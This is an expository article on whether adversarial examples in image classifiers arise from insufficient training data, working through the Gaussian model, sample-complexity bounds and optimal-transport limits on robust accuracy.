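# Do adversarial examples come from too little training data?

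## What does it mean to blame adversarial examples on too little data?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a training set of labelled pictures. They can label new pictures very accurately, but a change too small for people to notice can make them mislabel a picture, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They have known of the problem in neural networks for more than a decade, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, review six groups of theories and find no consensus on its cause.

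One theory is that the network had enough training pictures to learn to be accurate, but too few to learn to withstand small changes to them. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made the mathematical case for this theory in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. A year later, in one paragraph of an appendix to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) replied that their own experiments did not fit the earlier paper's mathematical model. The two papers share three authors, and together they leave the question only partly settled.

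### A panda, a gibbon and a budget

The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For every number in the image, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error. They then moved each number in that direction by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image file. The new image looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the added pattern by itself "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern is not just a faint picture of a gibbon.

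Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small steps can matter with the example of a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If it has n inputs and its weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. Although ε is tiny, n is 150,528 for a colour picture 224 pixels square, so the small contributions add up.

Any definition of an adversarial example needs a limit on the change, since an adversary with no limit could replace the panda with a gibbon. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and its meaning depends on how we measure the change. Two common measures, or norms, are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate (here, any single number in the image). The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes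 to the coordinates.

The difference is easy to see on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. An adversary who changes every number by that much makes a change of Euclidean (ℓ2) length 1.74. Ilyas and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, that allows only about 2.3/255 per number, though the adversary may also put the whole 0.5 into one number.

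### Two kinds of accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. For a classifier f and a randomly drawn input x with label y:

standard accuracy = P[ f(x) = y ]

robust accuracy at ε = P[ f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

One adversarial example within the budget is enough to count an input as a failure. The unmodified input is one of the x′, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. Robust accuracy also cannot rise as ε grows. A classifier is robust if it has high robust accuracy at a stated budget. The accuracy must be high because, with two equally common classes, a useless program that always returns the same label has a robust accuracy of one half.

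Nobody can try every x′, so researchers run a set of strong search procedures, called attacks, and count an input as safe if all of them fail. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. Even measured this way, robust accuracy can be far below standard accuracy. At the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in their comparison had a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%, while one of the more robust networks had a robust accuracy of 71.07%. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar drop in the ℓ2 norm. Their ordinary network fell from 95.25% on clean pictures to 4.49% at a budget of 0.25 and to zero at 0.5.

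The formula compares the prediction on the altered input x′ with the label of the original x, but one could instead compare it with the true label of x′. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) compares the two conventions and shows that they can give different results. If an input lies within ε of the true border between classes, even the perfect labelling rule makes robust errors under the original-label convention, whereas it never does under the true-label convention. The two conventions agree when the budget is too small to change what a picture shows. The choice matters for the question of whether an adversarial example has in some sense joined the class the network assigns to it.

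### Training against an adversary, and how many examples it takes

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its average loss, a numerical measure of error, on the training pictures. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture instead, with the correct label kept:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x′, y) ]

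*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this as a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In practice, the training program only approximates the inner maximum. For each batch, it moves every picture a few small steps in the direction that increases the loss, pulling it back whenever it leaves the budget, and then updates the network on the results. Ilyas and colleagues used seven such steps per picture. Their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 70.90% at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where the ordinary network had none, but its standard accuracy was 90.83%, compared with 95.25% for the ordinary network.

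Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Standard accuracy and robust accuracy each have their own sample complexity, and the two numbers need not be close. Schmidt and colleagues observed that most work on defences assumed that a training set large enough for standard accuracy would also be large enough for robust accuracy. They showed that this assumption is false in the Gaussian model, a simple mathematical setting where the two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points with opposite means.

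Schmidt and colleagues also had a practical reason to suspect a shortage of data. When they trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, it could fit the training pictures even against the adversary, but its robust accuracy on the test pictures was only 47%. A gap like this between training and test performance usually means there were too few training examples. They cautiously concluded that the larger sample complexity accounts "at least partially" for the difficulty of training robust classifiers.

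### Four explanations that exclude one another

Blaming the data is one option among several. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classification algorithm might be vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists. Evidence would be a proof, or a measurement on real data, that inputs from different classes lie so close together that any classifier must fail on many of them at the given budget.
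2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data. A lower bound that binds every learning algorithm would support this, as would robust accuracy that keeps rising with more data after standard accuracy has levelled off.
3. The available data suffice in principle, but the computation is intractable. Here one would want a proof that any fast method of robust learning could also solve a problem that mathematicians have good reason to think hard, such as breaking a cipher.
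4. Researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. A new training method that reached high robust accuracy with the same data and affordable computing would show this directly.

The explanations exclude one another because they depend on three questions asked in order. The first is whether a robust classifier exists, the second is whether the data are enough to identify one, and the third is whether a computer can find it in reasonable time. The first question answered "no" gives the explanation. If all three answers are "yes", the only explanation left is that nobody has found the right algorithm yet. But the explanations exclude one another only for a fixed task, norm and budget. A classifier that withstands ε = 0.01 may exist when none withstands ε = 0.5, and Schmidt and colleagues noted that networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, already reached around 90% accuracy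 against large ℓ∞ changes, while networks on CIFAR-10 did far worse.

Some of the disagreement is also about how much data counts as "too much". Bubeck and colleagues argued against the data explanation with a theorem that robust learning needs relatively few examples whenever a robust classifier exists and the data meet certain conditions. They acknowledged that the result of Schmidt and colleagues supports the other side, but remarked that the extra data required there grows only with the square root of the number of input coordinates. That growth is modest to a theorist. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 coordinates, and the square root of that is about 55. If the same factor applied there (constants aside), the training set would have to grow from 50,000 pictures to more than 2.7 million. Someone who has to collect and label photographs might reasonably say that 50,000 is too few.

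Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) kept the list unchanged in an extended version of their work, *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, and judged that a year of further research had not changed the overall picture much. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, list five possibilities instead of four. The added one is that robust classifiers exist but all of them are too slow to run, rather than too slow to find. Like Bubeck and colleagues, they classify the Gaussian model as a case of data shortage.

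### The disputed paragraph

The explanation that Ilyas and colleagues favour is not on the list because they asked why ordinary training yields a fragile classifier, while Bubeck and colleagues asked what stands in the way of a robust one. Ilyas and colleagues answer that pictures contain non-robust features, meaning patterns that predict the label on new data but that a change within the budget can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use these patterns along with all the others.

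In Appendix A they compare this account with its rivals, and they discuss data shortage under the heading "Insufficient data". They first summarize the Gaussian model, in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but not a robust one. They then object that under this model adversarial inputs "cannot be utilized as inputs of the opposite class", as they had been in their own experiments, unless the adversary is "strong enough", in which case "no robust classifier exists". This objection combines a claim about the model, an exception to that claim, and a contrast with an experiment, and each of these could be wrong even if the others are right.

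The claim concerns the Gaussian model and does not by itself apply to photographs. Ilyas and colleagues assert it without a derivation, and the word "utilized" needs interpreting. They refer to an experiment that used adversarial examples as training data, so the natural reading is that a learner given adversarial inputs under the opposite label will not end up with a classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs. A weaker reading is that the altered inputs do not really belong to the opposite class. But that is true by definition under the original-label convention, and it does not conflict with the experiment, where the altered pictures still looked like their old class to any person. Only the first reading gives the objection any force. Read that way, the claim is mathematical, so a proof could establish it or a single counterexample could refute it.

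The exception is an adversary whose budget is large enough to move an input into the region of the other class. A model could well learn about the other class from such inputs. But by the reasoning of Ilyas and colleagues, no classifier could withstand that budget, so the case would fall under the first of Bubeck and colleagues' explanations, not the second. Ilyas and colleagues assume that adversarial inputs become useful as examples of the opposite class at the same budget at which robust classifiers cease to exist. If the inputs became useful at a smaller budget, the claim would be false for the budgets in between, where a robust classifier exists but a model could still learn the opposite class from adversarial inputs.

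By contrast, Ilyas and colleagues labeled each adversarial picture as the wrong class it was designed to be mistaken for, trained new networks only on these pictures, and found that the networks classified ordinary test pictures far better than chance. On CIFAR-10 they made the pictures with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the same budget at which their adversarially trained network kept 70.90% robust accuracy. So the exception does not seem to apply to most test pictures, judging by known attacks. If the claim about the Gaussian model is right, photographs must then differ from that model in some way that matters. That would not mean there are enough photographs for robust learning.

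Ilyas and colleagues did not draw that conclusion either. In the same paragraph they write that their account "does not explicitly contradict the main thesis" of Schmidt and colleagues, and they go on to derive the thesis from it. Robust training makes a network discard the non-robust features. Each training picture then carries less usable information, so the network needs more pictures. On this view, the larger sample complexity is real but results from the kind of features that pictures contain. In an earlier footnote, they also grant that adversarial vulnerability may have other causes, and cite Schmidt and colleagues for one of them. The objection therefore applies only to the narrower idea that a lack of examples could, on its own, produce adversarial inputs from which a new network can learn the opposite class.

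## How can data be enough for accuracy but not for robustness?

The Gaussian model, on which the disputed paragraph depends, is simple enough to work through by hand. An input is a list of d numbers, and there are two classes, +1 and −1. To produce an example, Schmidt and colleagues toss a fair coin for the label y and then set

x = yθ + σg

Here θ is a fixed list of d numbers unknown to the learner, g is a list of d independent draws from the standard bell curve, and σ is the size of the noise. Inputs of class +1 scatter around θ and those of class −1 around −θ. Schmidt and colleagues give θ a Euclidean length of √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. They let σ grow with the dimension, up to a constant multiple of d^(1/4). In high dimensions the noise in any one coordinate is therefore much larger than the signal, so a learner has to combine many coordinates to tell the classes apart.

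### Why one example can be enough

Multiplying an example by its label gives a noisy copy of θ. The simplest learner uses one such copy, w, and labels a new input +1 if the input's inner product with w (the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products) is positive.

Suppose the new input belongs to class +1. Both w and the input contain θ, which contributes about 1 per coordinate to their inner product, or d in total. Both also contain noise, and the products of the two noises have size σ², but their signs are random, so over d coordinates they add up to only about σ²√d. For the signal to exceed the noise, d must be well above σ²√d, so σ must be well below d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues prove that if σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), one example gives a classifier with at most 1% error, with high probability.

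An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ε chooses the sign of each change so that it lowers the inner product, as in the weighted sum of Goodfellow and colleagues. The total reduction is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. Since w consists mostly of noise, its entries have an average size of about 0.8σ, and the reduction is about 0.8εσd. The signal is only d, so the adversary succeeds once εσ is somewhat larger than 1.

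More examples help because averaging n noisy copies of θ divides the noise in w by √n. The adversary's gain from that noise shrinks by the same factor, and the learner is safe once n is on the order of ε²σ², which is ε²√d when σ is at its largest. Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging a constant times ε²√d examples gives at most 1% robust error for budgets up to 1/4. If the budget is below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough. They also prove that no algorithm can succeed with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, so averaging is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

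### A case with 10,000 coordinates

Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5, which is half of d^(1/4). The budget ε = 0.5 is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation and a quarter of the distance between the two class means in each coordinate.

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, state the exact error of any classifier of this form. Write ⟨w, θ⟩ for the inner product, ‖w‖₂ for Euclidean length, and Φ(t) for the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations above its mean. Then:

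standard accuracy = Φ( ⟨w, θ⟩ / σ‖w‖₂ )

robust accuracy at ε = Φ( (⟨w, θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) / σ‖w‖₂ )

With one example, each entry of w is ±1 plus noise of standard deviation 5. The three quantities in the formulas are then, on a typical draw:

- ⟨w, θ⟩ is about 10,000, because each coordinate contributes 1 on average.
- ‖w‖₂ is about 510, because the average squared entry is 1 + 25 = 26, and √260,000 ≈ 510.
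- ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700, because a bell-curve number with mean 1 and standard deviation 5 has an average absolute value of 4.07.

The standard accuracy is Φ(10,000 / (5 × 510)) = Φ(3.92), or 99.996%. The adversary subtracts 0.5 × 40,700 = 20,350, about twice the signal of 10,000, so the robust accuracy is Φ((10,000 − 20,350) / 2,550) = Φ(−4.06), or about 0.0025%. The classifier mislabels only about one ordinary input in 23,000, but under attack it correctly labels only about one in 40,000.

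Now average ten examples. The noise variance in each entry of w falls from 25 to 2.5. The signal is still about 10,000, but ‖w‖₂ falls to √35,000 ≈ 187 and ‖w‖₁ to about 15,060. The adversary now takes away 7,530. That leaves (10,000 − 7,530) / (5 × 187) = 2.64, and Φ(2.64) is 99.6%. The same calculation for other numbers of examples shows how quickly the change comes:

| Examples averaged | Signal | Adversary's gain at ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy |
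|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 12,200 | 7% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,800 | 57% |
| 7 | 10,000 | 8,600 | 91% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 99.6% |

The middle rows vary by several percentage points between draws. The break-even point of about five examples is close to the rough estimate ε²σ² = 6.25.

A robust classifier exists even where the one-example learner fails, because someone who knew θ could use it as w. The adversary could then reduce the margin by only 5,000. The remaining 5,000 would be ten standard deviations, for an error rate of about 10⁻²³. (At ε = 1 the adversary could cancel θ altogether, and no classifier would be robust.) The one-example learner fails only because one example does not determine θ well enough.

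The failure also depends on requiring the classifier to withstand *every* change within the budget. If each coordinate changes by 0.5 in a direction chosen by coin toss, the one-example classifier is still 99.995% accurate, because these changes add little to noise of size 5. A related theorem in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows that, for some classes of classifier, learning to withstand all but a small share of the permitted changes takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while learning to withstand all of them takes more.

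### Why a better algorithm does not help

The worked case shows only that averaging fails with one example. To cover every algorithm, Schmidt and colleagues assume that each entry of θ is a random draw from the standard bell curve, so no algorithm can have the right θ built in. They then ask what anyone could know about θ after seeing n examples.

Let z̄ be the average of the n noisy copies of θ. By Bayes' rule, someone who has seen the examples should believe that θ lies in a round cloud centred on

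m = n/(σ² + n) · z̄

which is the average, shrunk towards zero to allow for noise. A new input of class +1 is θ plus fresh noise. Judging by the sample alone, it therefore comes from a wider round cloud, also centred on m. A new input of class −1 comes from a cloud of the same shape centred on −m.

The adversary subtracts m from every input of class +1 and adds m to every input of class −1. The two clouds now coincide, centred on the origin. Any classifier assigns some share p of this common cloud to class −1 and the rest to class +1. It is therefore wrong on a share p of class +1 and a share 1 − p of class −1, so its average error is exactly one half.

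The adversary can do this only if no entry of m is larger than ε. Averaged over all possible samples, the entries of m follow a bell curve with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), which is roughly √n/σ when n is small compared with σ². The largest of d such numbers is about √(2 log d) times the standard deviation, so the adversary can make the shift as long as n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d). Schmidt and colleagues use 8 instead of 2 to be safe, and setting σ² proportional to √d gives their lower bound.

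The adversary removes m but leaves most of θ in place, because the entries of θ have a typical size of 1, while those of m are only about √n/σ, or 0.2 for one example with σ = 5. Someone who knew θ could still classify the shifted inputs correctly. The shift removes the part of θ that can be learned from the sample. It is the same for all inputs of a class and does not depend on the classifier, so it fools every learner that has seen the same sample. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with the familiar observation that adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another.

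The bound describes how the number of examples needed grows with d, and it can be weak for a particular d. For d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, it is 0.25 × 25 / (8 × 9.2), or 0.085 examples, which rules out nothing. The argument behind it gives a useful bound at a larger budget, ε = 0.9, with one example and bell-curve entries for θ. The entries of m then have a standard deviation of 0.196, and the probability that all 10,000 are smaller than 0.9 in absolute value is about 96%. Every algorithm's expected robust error is therefore at least 48%, although someone who knew θ could still classify almost perfectly at that budget. With two examples, the probability drops to nearly zero and the argument no longer gives a useful bound.

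### A model without the gap

Schmidt and colleagues constructed a second model, the Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1. The entries of θ are again ±1, and each input coordinate matches the corresponding entry of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is small. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is enough for standard accuracy, as before.

If d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate is right 60% of the time. One example, used as w, agrees with a new input of the same class in about 5,200 coordinates and disagrees in 4,800. The inner product is therefore about 400, with a standard deviation of 98, and the classifier is right more than 99.99% of the time. But an adversary with budget ε can reduce the inner product by 10,000ε, so a budget of 0.04 cancels the 400. Even using θ itself as w would not help a linear classifier much, because the inner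 product would be about 2,000, which a budget of 0.2 cancels. For the smaller budgets that a linear classifier can withstand, Schmidt and colleagues prove that learning a robust one again takes on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

But when the adversary's budget is below 1, the gap between the two sample complexities disappears if we replace every positive number in the input with +1 and every negative number with −1 before classifying. Such an adversary cannot move a coordinate from +1 or −1 past zero, so this step restores the original input exactly, and the one-example classifier keeps its accuracy of more than 99.99%.

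Thresholding does not help in the Gaussian case above. About 8% of an input's coordinates lie within 0.5 of zero, and the adversary can flip the sign of each of them. After thresholding both the example and the new input, their inner product would be about 250, and flipping the right signs would reduce it by about 780. Standard learning is equally easy in the two models, but only the Bernoulli model's inputs have a structure that lets a classifier undo the attack. Schmidt and colleagues designed that model with MNIST in mind, because most pixels in MNIST's handwritten digits are almost fully black or white.

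### How large can the gap be?

Later theorems give gaps ranging from none to exponential, largely because they compare different things. Dan and colleagues allow Gaussian classes of any shape and changes measured in any norm, and study how quickly a learner's error approaches the lowest achievable error. For both standard and robust learning, the excess error shrinks in proportion to d/n, multiplied by a factor of roughly e^(−r²/8), where r is the distance between the classes in units of noise. For robust learning, r is the distance that remains after the adversary has pushed the classes as close together as the budget allows. With an ℓ2 budget, robust learning can be slower by anything from a constant factor to one exponential in d.

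An exponential slowdown in this sense may not matter in practice. In the worked case, r is 40 without the adversary and 20 with it, so the two factors have a ratio of e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵. But the lowest achievable errors are around 10⁻⁸⁹ and 10⁻²³, both too small to observe. Dan and colleagues also found a weakness in plain averaging. With unlimited data, it converges to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible when the data distribution is fully known, which need not be the most robust. The two coincide in the worked case because all entries of θ have the same size. Their own method first subtracts the adversary's best shift from the estimated mean.

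Papers also use different benchmarks. According to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a 2024 analysis by Dohmatob compares linear classifiers with the best robust linear classifier rather than the Bayes-optimal one. Rates from different papers therefore cannot be ranked directly.

Gaussian clouds always overlap a little, whereas the classes in many real tasks seem to be well separated. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) assumes that some linear classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at the given budget. A common method, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the training points, then has a standard error of order 1/n. But every learning algorithm has a robust error of at least order d/n on some distributions of this kind. The gap is therefore a factor of d, compared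 with √d in the Gaussian model. It occurs when the classes are only just far enough apart, so that only one boundary is perfectly robust. Finding that boundary requires training points near the edges of both classes, and the number required grows with d.

The dependence on d disappears when the classes are separated by more than the budget requires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm that goes through the training points one at a time, makes the worst permitted change to each, and corrects the classifier whenever it gets the changed point wrong. Its robust error is of order 1/n, with a constant that depends on how far the separation exceeds what the budget requires. At least for linear classifiers, then, a large gap between classes makes it harder to attribute adversarial examples to too little training data.

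Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, obtain an exponential gap, but under the true-label convention, where a classifier fails only if its answer is wrong for the altered input itself. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly every input lies close to any region that has more than a negligible probability. So even if a classifier rarely makes mistakes, a small change can move almost any input into the region where it does. To be robust, the learner must reduce its ordinary error to an exponentially small level, which takes exponentially many examples. Under the original-label convention, the results known at the time gave only polynomial gaps. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, have since constructed an exponential one.

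Two papers prove that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, which seems at first to contradict all of this. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, first proved it for classes of classifiers that contain a perfectly robust one, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, extended it to classes that don't. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension V of the class, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible combination. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, about V/β examples are enough to bring the robust error down to β, whatever the data distribution and whatever changes the adversary may make.

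Both methods train many robust classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. Suppose the vote is wrong on an altered version of an example that the learner has left out. Then at least half of the classifiers trained without that example get the altered version wrong, while every classifier trained with the example gets it right. The errors therefore show which examples each classifier has not seen. A class of VC dimension V can produce only a limited number of error patterns, so Hanneke and Shaeiri deduce that at most 60V examples can cause such a failure, however large the sample. The vote is essential because choosing a single classifier from the class, as adversarial training does, can fail even for very simple classes, as Montasser and two co-authors showed in 2019. For some classes, however, the number of training runs must grow exponentially with V, no matter how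 many examples are available.

These guarantees hold for the worst possible distribution, so they are compatible with the Gaussian model. Linear classifiers of the kind in the worked case have a VC dimension of 10,000, so the guarantee for 1% error requires about a million examples, times a constant. In the worked case, robust learning by averaging needed ten examples, and ordinary learning needed one. Both need far fewer examples in the Gaussian model than in the worst case, and the gap exists because the reduction is greater for ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri contrast their result with the additional examples that Schmidt and colleagues found were needed for a specific distribution. Robust learning does not require more examples in general, so if a shortage of data explains adversarial examples in photographs, it must be because of how photographs are distributed.

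A network can also lack robustness because it has too few parameters. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) show that a network with roughly N·d parameters can robustly classify N well-separated training points in d dimensions. But for some distributions, low robust error on new inputs requires a number of parameters exponential in d. This holds even if a linear classifier can separate the classes, though that classifier must then pass too close to many inputs to be robust. More data would not help a smaller network, yet it would show the same gap between training and test performance as the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues, so we can't tell from that gap alone whether a network lacked data or parameters. Fewer parameters suffice if the data lie on a surface of low dimension k, as many researchers believe images do, but the number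 is still exponential in k.

### Are photographs like the Gaussian model?

None of these theorems establishes that real images resemble the distributions they assume. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a more complicated distribution is at least as hard to learn robustly as the Gaussian model if it can simulate that model, but they do not prove that any collection of photographs can. Their experiments on image collections test the prediction that robustness needs more data, not whether the model describes the images.

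Real images might need fewer examples than the lower bound suggests, for two reasons. One is that their noise may be smaller. The number of examples needed is of the order of ε²σ², which grows with the dimension only because σ does. If σ were 1 instead of 5 in the worked case, the adversary would gain about 5,800 against a signal of 10,000, and one example would give almost perfect robust accuracy at ε = 0.5. The right value of σ is not obvious for photographs, where the variation within a class comes from pose, lighting and background, and neighbouring pixels tend to vary together.

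The other is prior knowledge. The lower bound is an average over all possible values of θ, so an algorithm could do well on the few values that correspond to real images while failing on most of the rest. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, already have some prior knowledge built in, because they look for the same local patterns everywhere in a picture. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building in more could allow networks to learn robust classifiers from fewer examples, although researchers usually leave as much as possible for the network to learn from data.

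## When does no robust classifier exist at all?

In the worked case of the Gaussian model, someone who knew θ could classify almost perfectly at a budget of 0.5, so the one-example learner failed there for lack of data. At a larger budget, even full knowledge of θ is not enough. Since every entry of θ is +1 or −1, a classifier that uses θ itself as w gives all coordinates equal weight. The adversary moves every coordinate by ε towards the other class, which reduces the signal in each from 1 to 1 − ε and leaves the noise as it was. For ε below 1, the robust accuracy is therefore

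Φ( (1 − ε)√d / σ )

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove that no other classifier does better, linear or not. With √d = 100 and σ = 5, the formula gives:

| Budget ε | Standard deviations left | Best possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | all but about 10⁻²³ |
| 0.8 | 4 | 99.997% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 97.7% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 84% |
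| 0.99 | 0.2 | 58% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |

At ε = 1, the adversary can make the two classes coincide. It uses the same shift as in the lower bound for small samples, but with θ itself in place of the learner's best estimate of θ. Training data could only reveal θ, and the classes coincide even when θ is known, so more data cannot help.

Robust classification becomes impossible at half the budget needed to make one class look like the other, because the adversary can alter both classes and has to move each only half of the distance between them. Turning inputs of class +1 into typical inputs of class −1 would mean shifting them by 2θ, which takes a budget of 2.

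The sharp cut-off at 1 comes from giving all entries of θ the same size. If the sizes differ, the adversary erases every coordinate whose entry is smaller than ε and weakens the others by ε. If the entries of θ are drawn from the standard bell curve, as in the lower-bound proof of Schmidt and colleagues, the formula of Bhagoji and colleagues gives a best possible robust accuracy that is nearly perfect at ε = 1, about 98% at ε = 2 and about 66% at ε = 3. It falls to 50% only when ε exceeds the largest of the 10,000 entries, which is typically about 4. Bhagoji and colleagues independently noticed that the erased coordinates are non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

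### A gap of 2ε

Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are no more than 2ε apart. The picture halfway between them is within ε of both, so the adversary can produce it from either. Any label a classifier gives the halfway picture is wrong for at least one of the originals. Perfect robustness therefore requires any two inputs with different labels to be more than 2ε apart.

Such a gap is also enough for a robust classifier to exist. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, using a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class. An input moved by ε is still within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other, so it keeps its label. But building this classifier requires knowing where each class lies, including pictures nobody has taken yet.

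For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the condition always fails at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, because the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about a sixteenth as large.

One close pair rules out perfection but lowers accuracy only slightly, so the number of close pairs matters. Suppose four cats sit at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, four dogs sit at 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5, and the budget is 1. A cat and a dog within 2 of each other cannot both be safe. We can form two such pairs without using any animal twice (3 with 4.5, and 4 with 5.5), so every classifier must fail on at least two of the eight animals. A classifier that puts the border at 4.25 fails on exactly two, the cat at 4 and the dog at 4.5.

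Bhagoji and colleagues prove that this count is exact for any two equally common classes:

least possible robust error = ½ (1 − D)

To find D, we pair the inputs of one class with those of the other so that as few pairs as possible are more than 2ε apart. D is the share of pairs that are still more than 2ε apart. In the example, we can get at most two of the four pairs within 2ε, so D is ½ and the least possible error is ¼, or two animals in eight. Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, which means moving one probability distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty is zero for moves of up to 2ε and a fixed amount for longer ones.

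The error cannot be smaller, since each close pair forces at least one mistake. It is harder to show that some classifier makes no further mistakes. For a finite number of inputs, this follows from a classical theorem about matching the members of two groups. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof of the general formula. They also showed that no classifier can do better than a coin toss if and only if the two classes can be paired off completely within a distance of 2ε.

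We can check this with the Gaussian model. At ε = 0.9, the adversary can move the centres of the two clouds to 0.1θ and −0.1θ, which are four standard deviations apart. At that distance, the clouds share about 4.6% of their probability. That fraction of each class can therefore be paired with points from the other class within 2ε, so D is 95.4% and the least possible error is 2.3%, which matches the 97.7% accuracy in the table. At ε = 1, a shift of 2θ changes each coordinate by exactly 2ε and moves one whole class onto the other, so D is zero.

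### When every mistake is close to everything

A classifier can also be vulnerable when its classes are far apart. Under the true-label convention, the robust error is the probability of the region of mistakes after we enlarge it by ε on all sides. In many high-dimensional spaces, a small enlargement covers almost everything. Diochnos and colleagues used this effect to derive their exponential lower bound on the training data needed.

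Suppose inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 picture, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the share of inputs within a given distance of an error is smallest when the errors fill everything on one side of a flat boundary. Even then, half of all inputs lie within an ℓ2 distance of 2.33 of an error, and 99% lie within 4.66. A typical input has a length of about 55, so an adversary can make nearly every input fail by changing it by about 8% of its length.

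Mathematicians call this phenomenon concentration of measure. Gilmer and co-authors used it to prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable for points spread evenly over a sphere. Fawzi and co-authors did the same for bell-shaped clouds, and Diochnos and colleagues for strings of random bits. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every space where the neighbourhood of any set with at least half of the probability covers almost everything. Their proof, like the example, first uses the adversary's reach to extend the region of mistakes to half of the space, and then to nearly all of it.

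The argument's first assumption is that the classifier makes mistakes. With an ordinary error of 10⁻²³ instead of 1%, the enlargement needed to reach one half would be 10 instead of 2.33, and a classifier with no errors would be perfectly robust under this convention. Concentration therefore shows only that a robust classifier must have almost no ordinary errors, not that no robust classifier exists.

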